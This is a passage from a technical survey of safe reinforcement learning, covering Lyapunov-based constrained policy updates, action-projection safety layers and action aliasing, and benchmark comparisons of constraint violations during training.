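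As in the 2018 method, the current policy serves as the baseline π_B, and in every state x a new policy π has to satisfy

E[ Q_L(x, a) | π ] − E[ Q_L(x, a) | π_B ] ≤ ε(x)

where Q_L is the state-action Lyapunov value and ε(x) the auxiliary cost. Chow and colleagues again use the constant ε = (1 − γ)(d₀ − D(π_B)). It adds the same amount, ε/(1 − γ), to Q_L for every action, and this amount cancels in the difference. What remains on the left is the average constraint advantage of π, so the condition becomes

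E[ A_D(x, a) | π ] ≤ (1 − γ)(d₀ − D(π_B)) in every state x

Inserting this into the exact formula at the start of the section gives D(π) ≤ d₀, whichever states the new policy visits, so a constraint enforced in every state needs no trust region for safety. In the staircase example, if the old policy is already at the limit, this constraint rejects the new policy because of the +0.09 near the stairs.

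The difficulty is that a system with continuous states has infinitely many such constraints. Chow and colleagues offer two ways round this.

### θ-projection: moving the parameters

The first approach, θ-projection, linearises the condition in the policy's parameters θ:

Δ · ∇E[ Q_L(x, a) ] ≤ ε in every state x

Enforcing this in the worst state would make the optimisation numerically unstable, so Chow and colleagues average it over M states sampled from the current policy. The constant part of Q_L has no gradient, which leaves the ordinary constraint value Q_D:

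Δ · (1/M) Σᵢ ∇E[ Q_D(xᵢ, a) ] ≤ (1 − γ)(d₀ − D(π_B))

Dividing by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

D(π_B) + Δ · (1/M) Σᵢ ∇E[ Q_D(xᵢ, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d₀

The vector multiplied by Δ estimates CPO's gradient b, so this is CPO's constraint, v + b·Δ ≤ 0. Chow and colleagues conclude that CPO without its line search is a special case of θ-projection. The derivation also shows that averaging the constraints removes everything specific to the Lyapunov function, and the policy that failed the test near the stairs then passes it.

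θ-projection replaces CPO's hard trust region with a penalty on the KL divergence, which Yang and colleagues criticise because its weight needs tuning. It also works with algorithms that learn from stored data, such as DDPG, whereas CPO needs fresh data from the current policy.

### a-projection: a safety layer that looks further ahead

The second approach, a-projection, keeps a separate constraint in each state but enforces it only in the states the agent reaches. It adds a safety layer to the policy network, like the one Dalal and colleagues use. Their layer limits the next reading of a sensor, while this one limits the rise in expected constraint cost over the rest of the run.

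Let u be the action the policy proposes, a_B the baseline's action, and q the gradient of Q_L with respect to the action, evaluated at a_B. The layer solves

minimise ½‖a − u‖² subject to q·(a − a_B) ≤ ε

This has the same form as the original layer's program, so the same derivation gives

a = u − λq, with λ = max(0, (q·(u − a_B) − ε) / (q·q))

In their 2019 preprint, Chow and colleagues write u + λq. The plus sign would push the action in the wrong direction and double the violation. The published version has a minus sign.

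Suppose u = (1, 0.5), a_B = (0.2, 0), q = (0.6, 0.8) and ε = 0.1. The proposed action would raise Q_L by 0.88, which is 0.78 too much. Since q·q = 1, λ = 0.78 and the layer returns (0.532, −0.124), which raises Q_L by exactly 0.1. With the preprint's sign, the layer would return (1.468, 1.124), which would raise Q_L by 1.66.

The linear forecast is reliable only near the baseline's action a_B, and u may be far from it. The published version therefore projects the mixture (1 − η)u + ηa_B instead of u, with η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5 in the example, the layer returns (0.396, −0.022). The forecast increase in Q_L is again 0.1, but this action is closer to a_B.

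Both approaches use neural networks to estimate the future constraint cost, so the 2018 proof doesn't cover either. In the preprint's abstract, Chow and colleagues described the algorithms as "guaranteeing near-constraint satisfaction" at every update. They changed "guaranteeing" to "enforcing" in the published abstract, and they concede in the paper that the method has "no provable safety guarantee" because it ignores approximation error. As a remedy, they propose a step much like CPO's recovery step, which performs gradient descent on the constraint cost whenever a policy exceeds the limit. They also suggest setting the limit slightly below its true value.

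### Results on simulated robots

Chow and colleagues combined each projection with DDPG and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO that learns only from fresh data. They compared the four combinations with the unconstrained algorithms and the Lagrangian method, using ten random seeds for each.

| Task | Constraint cost | Longest run | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | 1 per step at a speed above 1 | 200 steps | 50 |
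| Point-Circle | 1 per step outside the strip | 65 steps | 7 |
| Point-Gather | 1 per bomb | 15 steps | 4 (DDPG), 2 (PPO) |
| Ant-Gather | 1 per bomb | 500 steps | 10 (DDPG), 5 (PPO) |

The limits for Gather are far looser than the 0.1 and 0.2 that Achiam and colleagues used. Ant-Gather starts with eight bombs, so unless collected bombs reappear, no DDPG agent could have exceeded the limit of ten.

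The Lyapunov methods quickly brought the constraint cost below the limit and kept it there, while the Lagrangian method's cost hovered around the limit. In HalfCheetah-Safe and both Gather tasks, the Lagrangian method either earned clearly less reward (with DDPG) or exceeded the limit during training (with PPO). The exception was Point-Circle, where the Lagrangian method with PPO did about as well as the other methods on both reward and constraint satisfaction. With DDPG, it earned much more reward there but violated the constraint more often.

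In many cases a-projection learned faster than θ-projection and violated the constraint less. Chow and colleagues treat this as an advantage over CPO too, but the "CPO" in their comparison is their own PPO version of θ-projection, without the line search. The DDPG versions generally learned faster than the PPO versions because they could reuse old data, but they controlled the constraint cost less tightly.

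Each curve shows results for the best settings found in a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other options, including whether to use the recovery step. On a real robot, that search would require running many potentially unsafe policies.

### A robot in an office

In the remaining experiment, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal it could not see, without a map. It observed its position relative to the goal, its speed, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in 64 directions, up to 5 m away. The constraint cost measured how fast the robot was moving during collisions. Chow and colleagues wanted to let it brush lightly against a wall but not ram anything, so they limited the total cost instead of forbidding contact at every step.

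The robot trained in a simulated office of 22 by 18 m, with goals 5 to 10 m away and noise in its sensors and motors. A trial succeeded if the robot reached the goal before using up its collision limit. Over 50 runs, both Lyapunov methods succeeded more often than unconstrained DDPG and the Lagrangian method, whose robot tended to zigzag and collide more. The Lyapunov methods also did better than the other two in a larger building of 60 by 47 m with goals up to 15 m away, although every method did worse as the distance to the goal grew.

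However, every algorithm finished training with an average constraint cost above the limit of 100. Chow and colleagues blame approximation errors, randomness in the task and possibly too strict a limit. It is hard to judge how strict the limit was, because the experiments must have used a different cost scale from the one in the paper's appendix. The appendix divides the speed during contact by the 100 steps of a run, so a robot with a top speed of 7 km/h could accumulate only a few units in total.

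They then ran the a-projection policy on a real 150 kg Fetch robot. The robot completed five repetitions of 12 tasks in a working office, covering 500 m through narrow corridors. It avoided fixed obstacles and pedestrians, and stopped several times when it found no clear path. It also wobbled in a way it hadn't in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. Since the policy was trained in simulation, the test supports using it on a real robot but doesn't show that the robot could have learned safely in the office.

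### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work keeps CPO's structure and changes one part of it, such as the recovery mode. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a trust-region method for hard constraints, describes C-TRPO, which adds a barrier term to the KL divergence so that the trust region contains only safe policies. C-TRPO still needs a recovery phase like CPO's when errors cause the policy to exceed the limit. PCPO has no such phase, but *CSPO* (2026) notes that PCPO's simpler update has the drawback of addressing the constraint only after the reward step.

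Other papers constrain different quantities. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* adds a second constraint that uses the mean and variance of the cost to bound the probability of a large excess. This addresses bad individual runs, which CPO's limit on the mean doesn't, though the bound on violations still loosens as γ approaches 1. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents ACPO, a version of CPO for long-run average costs with its own worst-case bounds.

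Lyapunov methods have moved towards correcting actions. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) trains the policy with a Lagrangian-style penalty and corrects its actions at run time with a closed-form projection derived from a learned Lyapunov function. The paper places this projection close to the work of Chow and colleagues. *CAPSULE* (2026) also adjusts actions, on the grounds that CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS provide safety only in expectation and can still violate constraints. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends safeguards for physical systems during both training and deployment. It describes CPO as more mathematically structured than a Lagrangian version of PPO, but harder to implement.

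## How projecting actions affects learning

When a safety layer or filter projects an action, the system executes a different action from the one the policy proposed. The reward and next state depend on the executed action, but the learning algorithm has to improve the policy that made the proposal. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of handling this, treating the projection as part of the environment or as part of the policy.

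### Two places for the projection

Most algorithms for continuous actions train an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the total future reward that follows an action in a given state. To improve the actor, the algorithm calculates which small change in the action would raise the critic's estimate most, then adjusts the policy's parameters θ to move the action that way.

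Let u be the proposed action and Π(u) the closest safe action. In the environment design, the agent acts in a world that responds to u as if it were Π(u). The critic Q_env(x, u) evaluates proposals, safe or not, and the learning algorithm stays the same. In the policy design, the projection is the last layer of the policy network, so the critic Q_pol(x, a) only ever evaluates safe actions. The algorithm must then also calculate the matrix J, which describes how Π(u) responds to small changes in u. For a deterministic policy, the parameters move in these directions:

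environment design: ∇θ π(x) · ∇ᵤ Q_env(x, u)

policy design: ∇θ π(x) · J · ∇ₐ Q_pol(x, Π(u))

*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier baseline that mixes the two designs. It trains the critic on executed actions but evaluates it at the proposed action when updating the actor. The critic has never trained on unsafe actions, so its estimates for them can be very inaccurate.

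Algorithms that learn only from the current policy's data have a similar pitfall. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) points out that they must record the proposed action rather than the executed one. This may be why Pham and colleagues' simulated robot arm never reached the target reward when it learned only from corrected actions.

### Action aliasing

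In the safety layer's worked example, the constraint was g·a ≤ 0.8 with g = (0.6, 0.8), and the projection moved the proposal (1, 0.5) to (0.88, 0.34). It moves the much worse proposal (1.48, 1.14) to the same point, along with every other proposal on the ray from (0.88, 0.34) in the direction of g. All of them lead to the same next state and reward, so the agent cannot tell from experience which of them was nearly safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

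In the policy design, aliasing appears in the matrix J. For a proposal that violates a single linear constraint,

J = I − gg′/(g′g) = [ 0.64  −0.48 ; −0.48  0.36 ]

where g′ is g written as a row and the semicolon separates the two rows. The second row is −0.75 times the first, so the matrix has rank 1 instead of 2. Multiplying it by g gives (0, 0), so it removes any part of a gradient that points along g. It leaves the direction along the boundary, (0.8, −0.6), unchanged.

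Suppose the critic's gradient at the executed action is (−1, −1), so smaller values of both components would earn more reward. Most of this gradient points into the safe set. Multiplying it by J gives (−0.16, 0.12), which is about a seventh as long and points along the boundary. The policy can move along the boundary to the best action there, but it can't move inside, where the better actions are.

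Each further constraint active at the projected point can remove another direction from the gradient. At a corner where two constraints meet, a policy with two action components may get no gradient. With a single component, any correction removes the whole gradient. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, illustrate this with an action that must not be negative. The projection returns 0 whether the network outputs −3 or −2.9. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when the network's outputs may be far from the safe set.

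In the environment design there is no J, but an exact critic is flat in the same directions, because aliased proposals have the same value. In fact, the two effects are mathematically the same. An exact critic satisfies Q_env(x, u) = Q_pol(x, Π(u)), and the chain rule then gives

∇ᵤ Q_env(x, u) = J · ∇ₐ Q_pol(x, Π(u))

With exact critics, both designs therefore make the same update. They differ in practice because trained critics are approximate. J removes the gradient along g however inaccurate the critic is, but a neural network that approximates Q_env is rarely perfectly flat. It probably extends some of the slope from inside the safe set past the boundary, which may be enough to guide the policy back. For this reason, Markgraf and colleagues expect aliasing to do more harm in the policy design.

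How much the lost gradient matters depends on where the best safe action lies. The best action for a hovering quadrotor is usually well inside the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues trained critics for one fixed state of this task and updated a policy 50 times with each design. Neither policy reached the best action. When a robot takes the shortest path around an obstacle, the best safe action is usually on the boundary, so it matters less that the policy cannot move inside. But in a similar test on a navigation task, the policy design still got stuck at a corner of the safe set.

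### Unbiased gradients

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, worked out what different algorithms need to do to account for the projection. They found that projection suits Q-learning badly. Q-learning has no actor and takes the action with the best estimated value, and if that action is unsafe, the closest safe action may not be the best safe one.

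Suppose a robot has two wheels with speeds a₁ and a₂, and the cost is (a₁ − a₂)² + (a₂ − 1)². The first term penalises veering and the second penalises driving at a speed other than 1. The best action is (1, 1), but a safety limit requires a₂ ≤ 0.5. The projection slows only the second wheel, giving (1, 0.5) and a cost of 0.5. Slowing both wheels to 0.5 would reduce the cost to 0.25. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend searching for the best action within the safe set instead of projecting afterwards.

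For deterministic policies, they show that an algorithm that ignores the projection generally gets a biased gradient, and that multiplying by J removes the bias. (If the safe set has a curved boundary, J also depends on the curvature.) J also causes the zero-gradient problem, but the zero gradient along g is correct because changing the proposal in that direction has no effect on the outcome.

A stochastic policy raises a different difficulty. If it draws proposals from a normal distribution, the projection piles up every unsafe proposal on the boundary, so the executed actions no longer have an ordinary probability density to differentiate. Gros and colleagues prove that the algorithm can use the density of the proposal together with the advantage A of the executed action:

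gradient = E[ ∇θ log π(u | x) · A(x, Π(u)) ]

Randomness also makes aliasing less severe, because some proposals may land inside the safe set and let the agent learn whether the actions there are better. This works only when the mean proposal is near the boundary. Suppose an action must not exceed 0 and proposals have a standard deviation of 1. If their mean is 1, about 16% of them are safe. If the mean is 3, only about one in 740 is safe, so the agent learns almost nothing about which way to move.

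### The same optimum by different routes

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs have the same optimal value function. Each policy produces the same sequence of proposed actions, executed actions and rewards in both. The designs differ only in whether the projection is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment.

For some algorithms, the learning process is identical too. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) uses a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates the value of states rather than actions. It evaluates each proposed action using the rewards and states that follow, which are the same in both designs. If the two designs start from the same parameters, they therefore make the same updates at every iteration.

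*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* addresses the broader worry that a filter prevents the agent from reaching the best safe performance. The paper considers a perfect filter, which intervenes only if an action could take the system out of the largest safe set. Such a filter leaves every safe action available, so the best policy in the filtered environment performs as well as the best safe policy without a filter. Any algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one.

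A more restrictive filter can lower the optimum, as the predictive filter with a 20-step plan does by capping the car's speed. The theorem also doesn't cover learning speed, which aliasing affects.

In the paper's experiments, a simulated car learned to reach a goal or drive round a circle, using soft actor-critic (SAC) and neural approximations of a perfect filter. Over five runs per task, the filtered agents matched or exceeded the final returns of both unfiltered SAC and CPO. On the circle task, the agent whose filter simulated each action's outcome also learned much faster than the others, probably because it spent no time on attempts that ended at the wall. The filtered agents achieved these results even though their filters replaced all unsafe actions proposed in a given state with the same fallback action, which is a more extreme form of aliasing than projection.

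Other results for SAC are less encouraging. Walter and colleagues trained it to balance a pendulum, treating the projection as part of the environment. Its average return fell from −14 without the projection to −1,083 with it, and the critic's error kept growing. With the same projection, PPO improved from −596 to −10. The convergence theorem doesn't rule out SAC's failure, because algorithms with neural networks generally have no guarantee of converging.

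### The designs compared

Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, holding a quadrotor in place, steering a point mass past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They used A2C and TD3, a refinement of DDPG with a deterministic policy. They trained each version seven times and tested each resulting policy with ten random seeds.

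The table gives TD3's average returns; higher (less negative) is better. The columns with remedies, which the next subsection explains, show results for the best of four weights. This favours them slightly, since the plain designs had no weight to tune. The last column shows how many times longer training took with the plain policy design than with the plain environment design.

| Task | Environment | Policy | Environment + reward penalty | Policy + distance loss | Policy + penalty critic | Time |
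|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

Without remedies, the environment design clearly outperformed the policy design on every task except the pendulum, where the two were close. Several runs of the policy design never converged. With remedies, at least one version of the policy design matched or beat the penalised environment design on every task, according to the paper's statistical tests. Small differences in the table mean little because returns varied widely between tests, with standard deviations of around 20 in navigation.

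The extra time comes from differentiating through the projection with a general-purpose solver. It was smallest in navigation, where the solver only had to check that an action lay in a given set. In the other tasks, the solver had to check that every possible next state lay in a safe set. Faster layers such as Πnet may shorten the extra time.

Kasaura and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the plain designs in an earlier benchmark on simulated robots. The environment design, which they included as a simple baseline, performed about as well as the specialised algorithms. Networks with a differentiable projection layer did no better than this baseline and could take a long time to train.

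With A2C, the two designs produced identical returns, as expected from the theory. Both did very badly on the pendulum, with an average return of −177 and about 170 corrections per test. The pendulum has only one motor, so a policy whose average proposed action is far outside the safe range gets almost no signal to move back inside it. But in navigation, plain A2C averaged −19.5, better than any version of TD3.

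### Penalties and distance losses

The most common remedy for the environment design subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the projection changes an action:

new reward = reward − w ‖u − Π(u)‖²

With w = 1, the proposals (1, 0.5) and (1.48, 1.14) have penalties of 0.04 and 1, so the critic can now distinguish them. The critic's estimates also include future penalties, so the agent learns to avoid states that lead to many corrections.

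In principle, the penalty need not make the best policy worse, because an agent can propose the safe action directly and earn the same reward without a penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make this argument but note that the penalty's weight still affects the result in practice. One likely reason is exploration. An agent that adds noise to its actions triggers penalties near the boundary even when its intended action is safe, so it learns to stay away from the boundary.

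Too large a penalty weight considerably lowered the return in Markgraf and colleagues' tests. In energy management with TD3, w = 1 reduced corrections from about 17 per test to zero, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. In navigation with A2C, even the smallest weight slightly lowered the return. At w = 2, the return fell from −19.5 to −56.1 and corrections rose from 57 to 100 per test. The penalty therefore doesn't reliably reduce corrections when the task itself leads the agent towards the boundary.

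For the policy design, a reward penalty can't restore the missing gradient, because J would remove it again. One can instead add w‖u − Π(u)‖² directly to the policy loss. This distance loss pulls each unsafe proposal straight towards its projection. The pull weakens as the proposal gets closer and vanishes at the boundary, so it can't move the policy to a better action inside the safe set. The loss also penalizes only the current correction, not later ones.

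Markgraf and colleagues propose overcoming both limits with a penalty critic, a second critic that learns from the proposed actions to predict the discounted total of future corrections. The policy update subtracts the penalty critic's gradient, which doesn't pass through J. Training with the penalty critic gave better returns than the distance loss on the pendulum, the quadrotor and energy management, where good actions often lie inside the safe set. The simpler distance loss did better in navigation, where good actions mostly lie on the boundary.

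### Correction penalties on a real quadrotor

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the penalty on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, with a predictive safety filter. They compared ordinary training with a method that filtered actions during training, penalised corrections with a weight α, and started each episode from a state the filter could certify. They examined performance, sample efficiency, safety and chattering. Chattering is jerky motion that occurs when a policy repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter repeatedly corrects it, and policies trained without the filter are especially prone to it.

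In simulation, the quadrotor had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its position limits. The maximum return was 250. With the filter on, policies from ordinary PPO training averaged 200. A penalty for constraint violations raised this to 210, and the new method with α = 1 reached 214. The new method's policies also gave commands that were less than half as jerky as those from ordinary training. The new method took about five times as long per training step but needed fewer steps.

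They then tested each simulation-trained policy in five flights on the real quadrotor, with the filter on. The maximum return was 375, and lower jerkiness is better.

| Training | Return | Jerkiness of commands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 264 | 237 |
| Ordinary, violation penalty | 312 | 144 |
| Filtered, α = 0.1 | 314 | 235 |
| Filtered, α = 1 | 316 | 200 |
| Filtered, α = 10 | 306 | 154 |

Training with the filter raised the return by up to 20% over ordinary training. But training with a simple penalty for violations and no filter achieved almost the same return and the smoothest flight. This weakens the evidence from the real quadrotor that filtered training improves the final policy.

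In simulation, the policies could also come to depend on the filter, as Yang and colleagues' navigation policies did. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off, the return of the policy trained with α = 1 fell from 214 to 31. With α = 10 it stayed at 211, although the quadrotor violated its limits without the filter. Aliasing may explain this dependence, because while the filter is on, a very unsafe proposal lowers the return no more than a slightly unsafe one unless the penalty is large enough. Proposals can therefore drift far outside the safe set during training.

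### Updating without the projection's gradient

Lin and colleagues avoid J altogether with a method based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which optimises a function over a convex set without projecting. In each state, their method takes these steps:

1. Project the proposal to get a safe action a, and compute the critic's gradient there.
2. Find the safe action c that lies farthest in the direction of this gradient.
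3. Set a reference action a + α(c − a), with α between 0 and 1. It is safe because it lies on the line between two safe actions.
4. Train the network to output the reference action.

Suppose an action must lie between 0 and 1, the network outputs −3, and the critic's estimate rises with the action. The projection returns 0, and its derivative J is zero at −3, so backpropagating through it gives the network no gradient. Lin and colleagues' method instead finds c = 1 and, with α = 0.1, moves a tenth of the way from 0 to c, which gives a reference action of 0.1. The network is then trained to raise its output from −3 towards 0.1.

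For a policy stored as a table with one action per state, the method provably never makes the policy worse and converges to a point where no small safe change improves it, provided the values are exact. With neural networks and no constraints, the method reduces to DDPG. In the paper's experiments, it significantly outperformed earlier algorithms for constrained actions. However, it must solve an optimisation problem for every state in each training batch, whereas the environment design projects only the actions it executes.

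### Maps that keep different actions apart

To be safe, the executed action must lie in the safe set, but it need not be the point closest to the policy's original action. Kasaura and colleagues tested two alternatives that move actions towards a centre of the safe set.

The first, α-projection, moves an unsafe action straight towards the centre until it reaches the boundary. This helps near a corner because actions on different lines from the centre end up at different points, rather than all at the corner. Unsafe actions on the same line still end up at the same point, so the gradient along that line is still zero. With only one action component, the method is identical to ordinary projection.

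Their own proposal, radial squashing, also moves safe actions. If an action is at distance r from the centre and the boundary in that direction is at distance s, the new distance is s·tanh(r/s). For s = 1, this moves actions at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 to 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. Different actions always give different results, so the gradient never vanishes, though at distance 2 it has 7% of its original size along the line from the centre. In the benchmark, both maps performed about as well as existing algorithms and needed less computation.

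The linear ray mask also moves every action towards the centre, but in proportion to its distance from the centre. If the farthest possible action in a given direction is at distance m, an action at distance r moves to rs/m. With s = 0.5 and m = 1, an unsafe action at 0.8 moves to 0.4, and a safe one at 0.4 moves to 0.2. The gradient along the line is halved everywhere. Walter and colleagues also propose a hyperbolic version, which is radial squashing rescaled so that the farthest action lands exactly on the boundary. It moves an action at 0.4 only to 0.34, but it keeps just 16% of the gradient at 0.8.

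They tested these maps in a differentiable simulator, where aliasing should matter most. There, an algorithm can pass gradients from the reward back through the equations of motion to the policy instead of estimating them from samples, but the gradients must also pass through the safeguard's J. The table shows average returns for one such algorithm, short-horizon actor-critic, over ten runs per task. The number of runs that failed to converge is in brackets, and the averages exclude those runs.

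| Safeguard in training | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Energy management |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 (1) | −157 (0) | −114,164 (1) |
| Closest-point projection | −8 (2) | −333 (0) | −89,167 (0) |
| Linear ray mask | −8 (0) | −251 (0) | −8,793 (0) |

On the quadrotor, where the best actions are mostly safe, projection and the ray mask both made learning worse, projection more so. Adding a distance loss to projection restored performance to about the level of unsafeguarded training. The hyperbolic ray mask with the same loss did best of all the safeguards on the quadrotor, and all of its runs converged on all three tasks. In energy management, both safeguards improved on the unsafeguarded result. Walter and colleagues suggest that smaller gradients stabilised learning in this noisy task. The linear ray mask's success there depended on the algorithm. With PPO, its return was −339,006, compared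 with −2,293 for projection.

Another variant ignored the ray mask's derivative and passed the gradient through unchanged. This closed the gap on the quadrotor, but five of the 30 runs across the three tasks failed to converge. The unchanged gradient is misleading when the action with the highest reward is unsafe, because the policy then moves towards the point where the line from the centre to that action crosses the safe boundary, which may not be the best safe action.

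The ray mask changes safe actions as well as unsafe ones. When Walter and colleagues tested a version that left safe actions unchanged, the quadrotor's return fell from −251 to −432. They conclude that a smooth map helps learning more than rare interventions do. However, the smooth map requires the designer to know the centre of the safe set. When the safeguard had to compute the centre at every step, training on the pendulum took about ten times as long as without a safeguard, compared with five times for projection.

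## Constraint violations measured during training

Researchers usually test their own methods on tasks and settings they chose. In "Constrained Policy Optimization", CPO stayed within its constraint limit better than a Lagrangian method did. "Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" then reported far fewer violations for PCPO than for CPO. Comparisons across many methods contradict the first result and weaken the second.

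### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for measuring how safely agents behave while they learn. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box, while avoiding hazards such as danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. Combining these three tasks with three robots (a simple point robot, a car and the four-legged "Doggo") and two densities of hazards gives 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

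In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. Each step with an unsafe interaction had a constraint cost of 1, and the limit was an average of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Training took 10 million steps, or 100 million for Doggo, with three runs per environment. Besides the return and cost of the final policy, they measured the cost rate, the total constraint cost of training divided by the number of steps. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, relative to unconstrained PPO.

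| Algorithm | Final return | Final excess over the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods roughly stayed within the limit, while CPO exceeded it in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues infer that approximation errors caused the violations, and that these environments are harder than those used in earlier tests of CPO. The result is more convincing because Achiam, a coauthor, was also the lead author of the CPO paper. But the tests left out CPO's learned safety margin, which had corrected for nearly all of its approximation error in the original experiments. Ray and colleagues also tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that better settings may exist.

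The Lagrangian methods stayed within the limit but lost most of the return. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned no return and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5% of PPO's, so these agents were safe mainly because they never learned to do the task. CPO earned 55% of PPO's return with Doggo but exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did.

An agent that meets a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 can still take 250,000 unsafe steps in a run of 10 million. Ray and colleagues point out that model-free algorithms without stored data can't avoid unsafe steps entirely, because they have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

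### Safety-Gymnasium and the effect of the software

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added robots and tasks to Safety Gym in *Safety-Gymnasium* and released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. Their group also built OmniSafe, a software framework for safe reinforcement learning research. The next table summarises their final results on 20 navigation tasks, with returns again relative to PPO.

| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit | Average return |
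|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 0.36 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 0.64 |
| CPO | 8 | 0.67 |
| PCPO | 9 | 0.40 |

PPO-Lagrangian was again the safest of the four. But TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses the same kind of trust region as CPO, did no better than CPO on either measure. Some of the advantage that Lagrangian methods seemed to have in Safety Gym may therefore depend on the underlying algorithm and its settings. PCPO was hardly safer than CPO and earned much less reward. In six easier tasks, where a robot had to run without breaking a speed limit, CPO and PCPO met the constraint in all six and PPO-Lagrangian met it in five.

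During training, PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung more widely than CPO's, so it spent more time both far above and far below the limit. Ji and colleagues also tested a Lagrangian method that sets the multiplier with a PID controller, which responds to the current excess, its accumulated total and its rate of change. This version spent less time far above the limit.

The same algorithms also produced different costs in different software. On one task with the point robot, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was 50% over the limit in SafePO and 23% under it in OpenAI's code. On another, CPO's final cost was 1.6 times the limit in SafePO and 3 times the limit in OpenAI's code. These differences are as large as many of those between algorithms.

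### A limit of zero

A limit of 25 is of little use for judging a safety layer, which is supposed to prevent every violation. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) set the limit to zero and built every method on TRPO with the same network size. They tested CPO, PCPO, three Lagrangian-style methods and two safety layers. One safety layer was from Dalal and colleagues, and the other moves the action step by step in the direction that lowers a learned estimate of future cost.

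CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods had trouble reaching zero violations. In a closer comparison on four tasks, the Lagrangian-style methods were the safest, though they lost a lot of reward with complex robots. CPO and PCPO kept more reward but were less safe. PCPO was much safer than CPO with a drone, but slightly less safe with several other robots.

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues worked well with the drone and a three-joint arm. Its costs rose sharply with a four-legged "ant", because a forecast that is linear in the action fits such a robot poorly. The agent also had no safety layer for the first third of training, when it ran plain TRPO to collect data for the cost model.

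### Longer training and more runs

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, ran the whole simulation on a graphics processor, which let them train each agent for 500 million steps with ten runs per task. They used eight tasks at three difficulty levels, again with a limit of 25. The table shows the number of these 24 combinations in which each method finished within the limit, and the number in which it had the highest return among the methods that did.

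| Method | Treatment of the constraint | Within the limit | Highest safe return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjustable multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | trust region and multiplier | 20 | 6 |
| PPO-PID | multiplier set by a PID controller | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | penalty that grows after violations | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | improves reward or cost, depending on the limit | 14 | 3 |
| PPO-Cost | fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
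| PPO-Sauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| PPO | none | 3 | 2 |

These results are from the end of training. For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far the cost exceeded the limit on average during training, at the easiest level. P3O learned fastest on average, but it had the largest excess on all but one of the tasks where any of the four exceeded the limit. On a task where a humanoid had to obey a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O all exceeded the cost limit on that task during training but finished within it. PPO-PID had a smaller excess than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit, although it finished within the limit less often across the three levels.

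All four methods clearly exceeded the limit at some stage on two tasks with the point robot. None of them did on two other tasks, but even unconstrained PPO finished within the limit on those, so they raise every method's safety score without testing its safety.

Tomilin and colleagues used their faster simulator to check how many runs a comparison needs. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval extended on average about 40% of the mean on either side. Five runs reduced this to 22%, and further runs narrowed it only slowly. Safety Gym used three runs per environment, so its averages over 18 environments are more trustworthy than its results for any single one. Tuning also affected the comparison. On a pushing task, changing one PPO setting raised the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. The costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID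 and FOCOPS were less sensitive to tuning and stayed close to the limit under most settings.

The comparison doesn't include CPO, PCPO or any method that corrects actions, so it can't update the earlier results for them.

### Replacement, projection and masking

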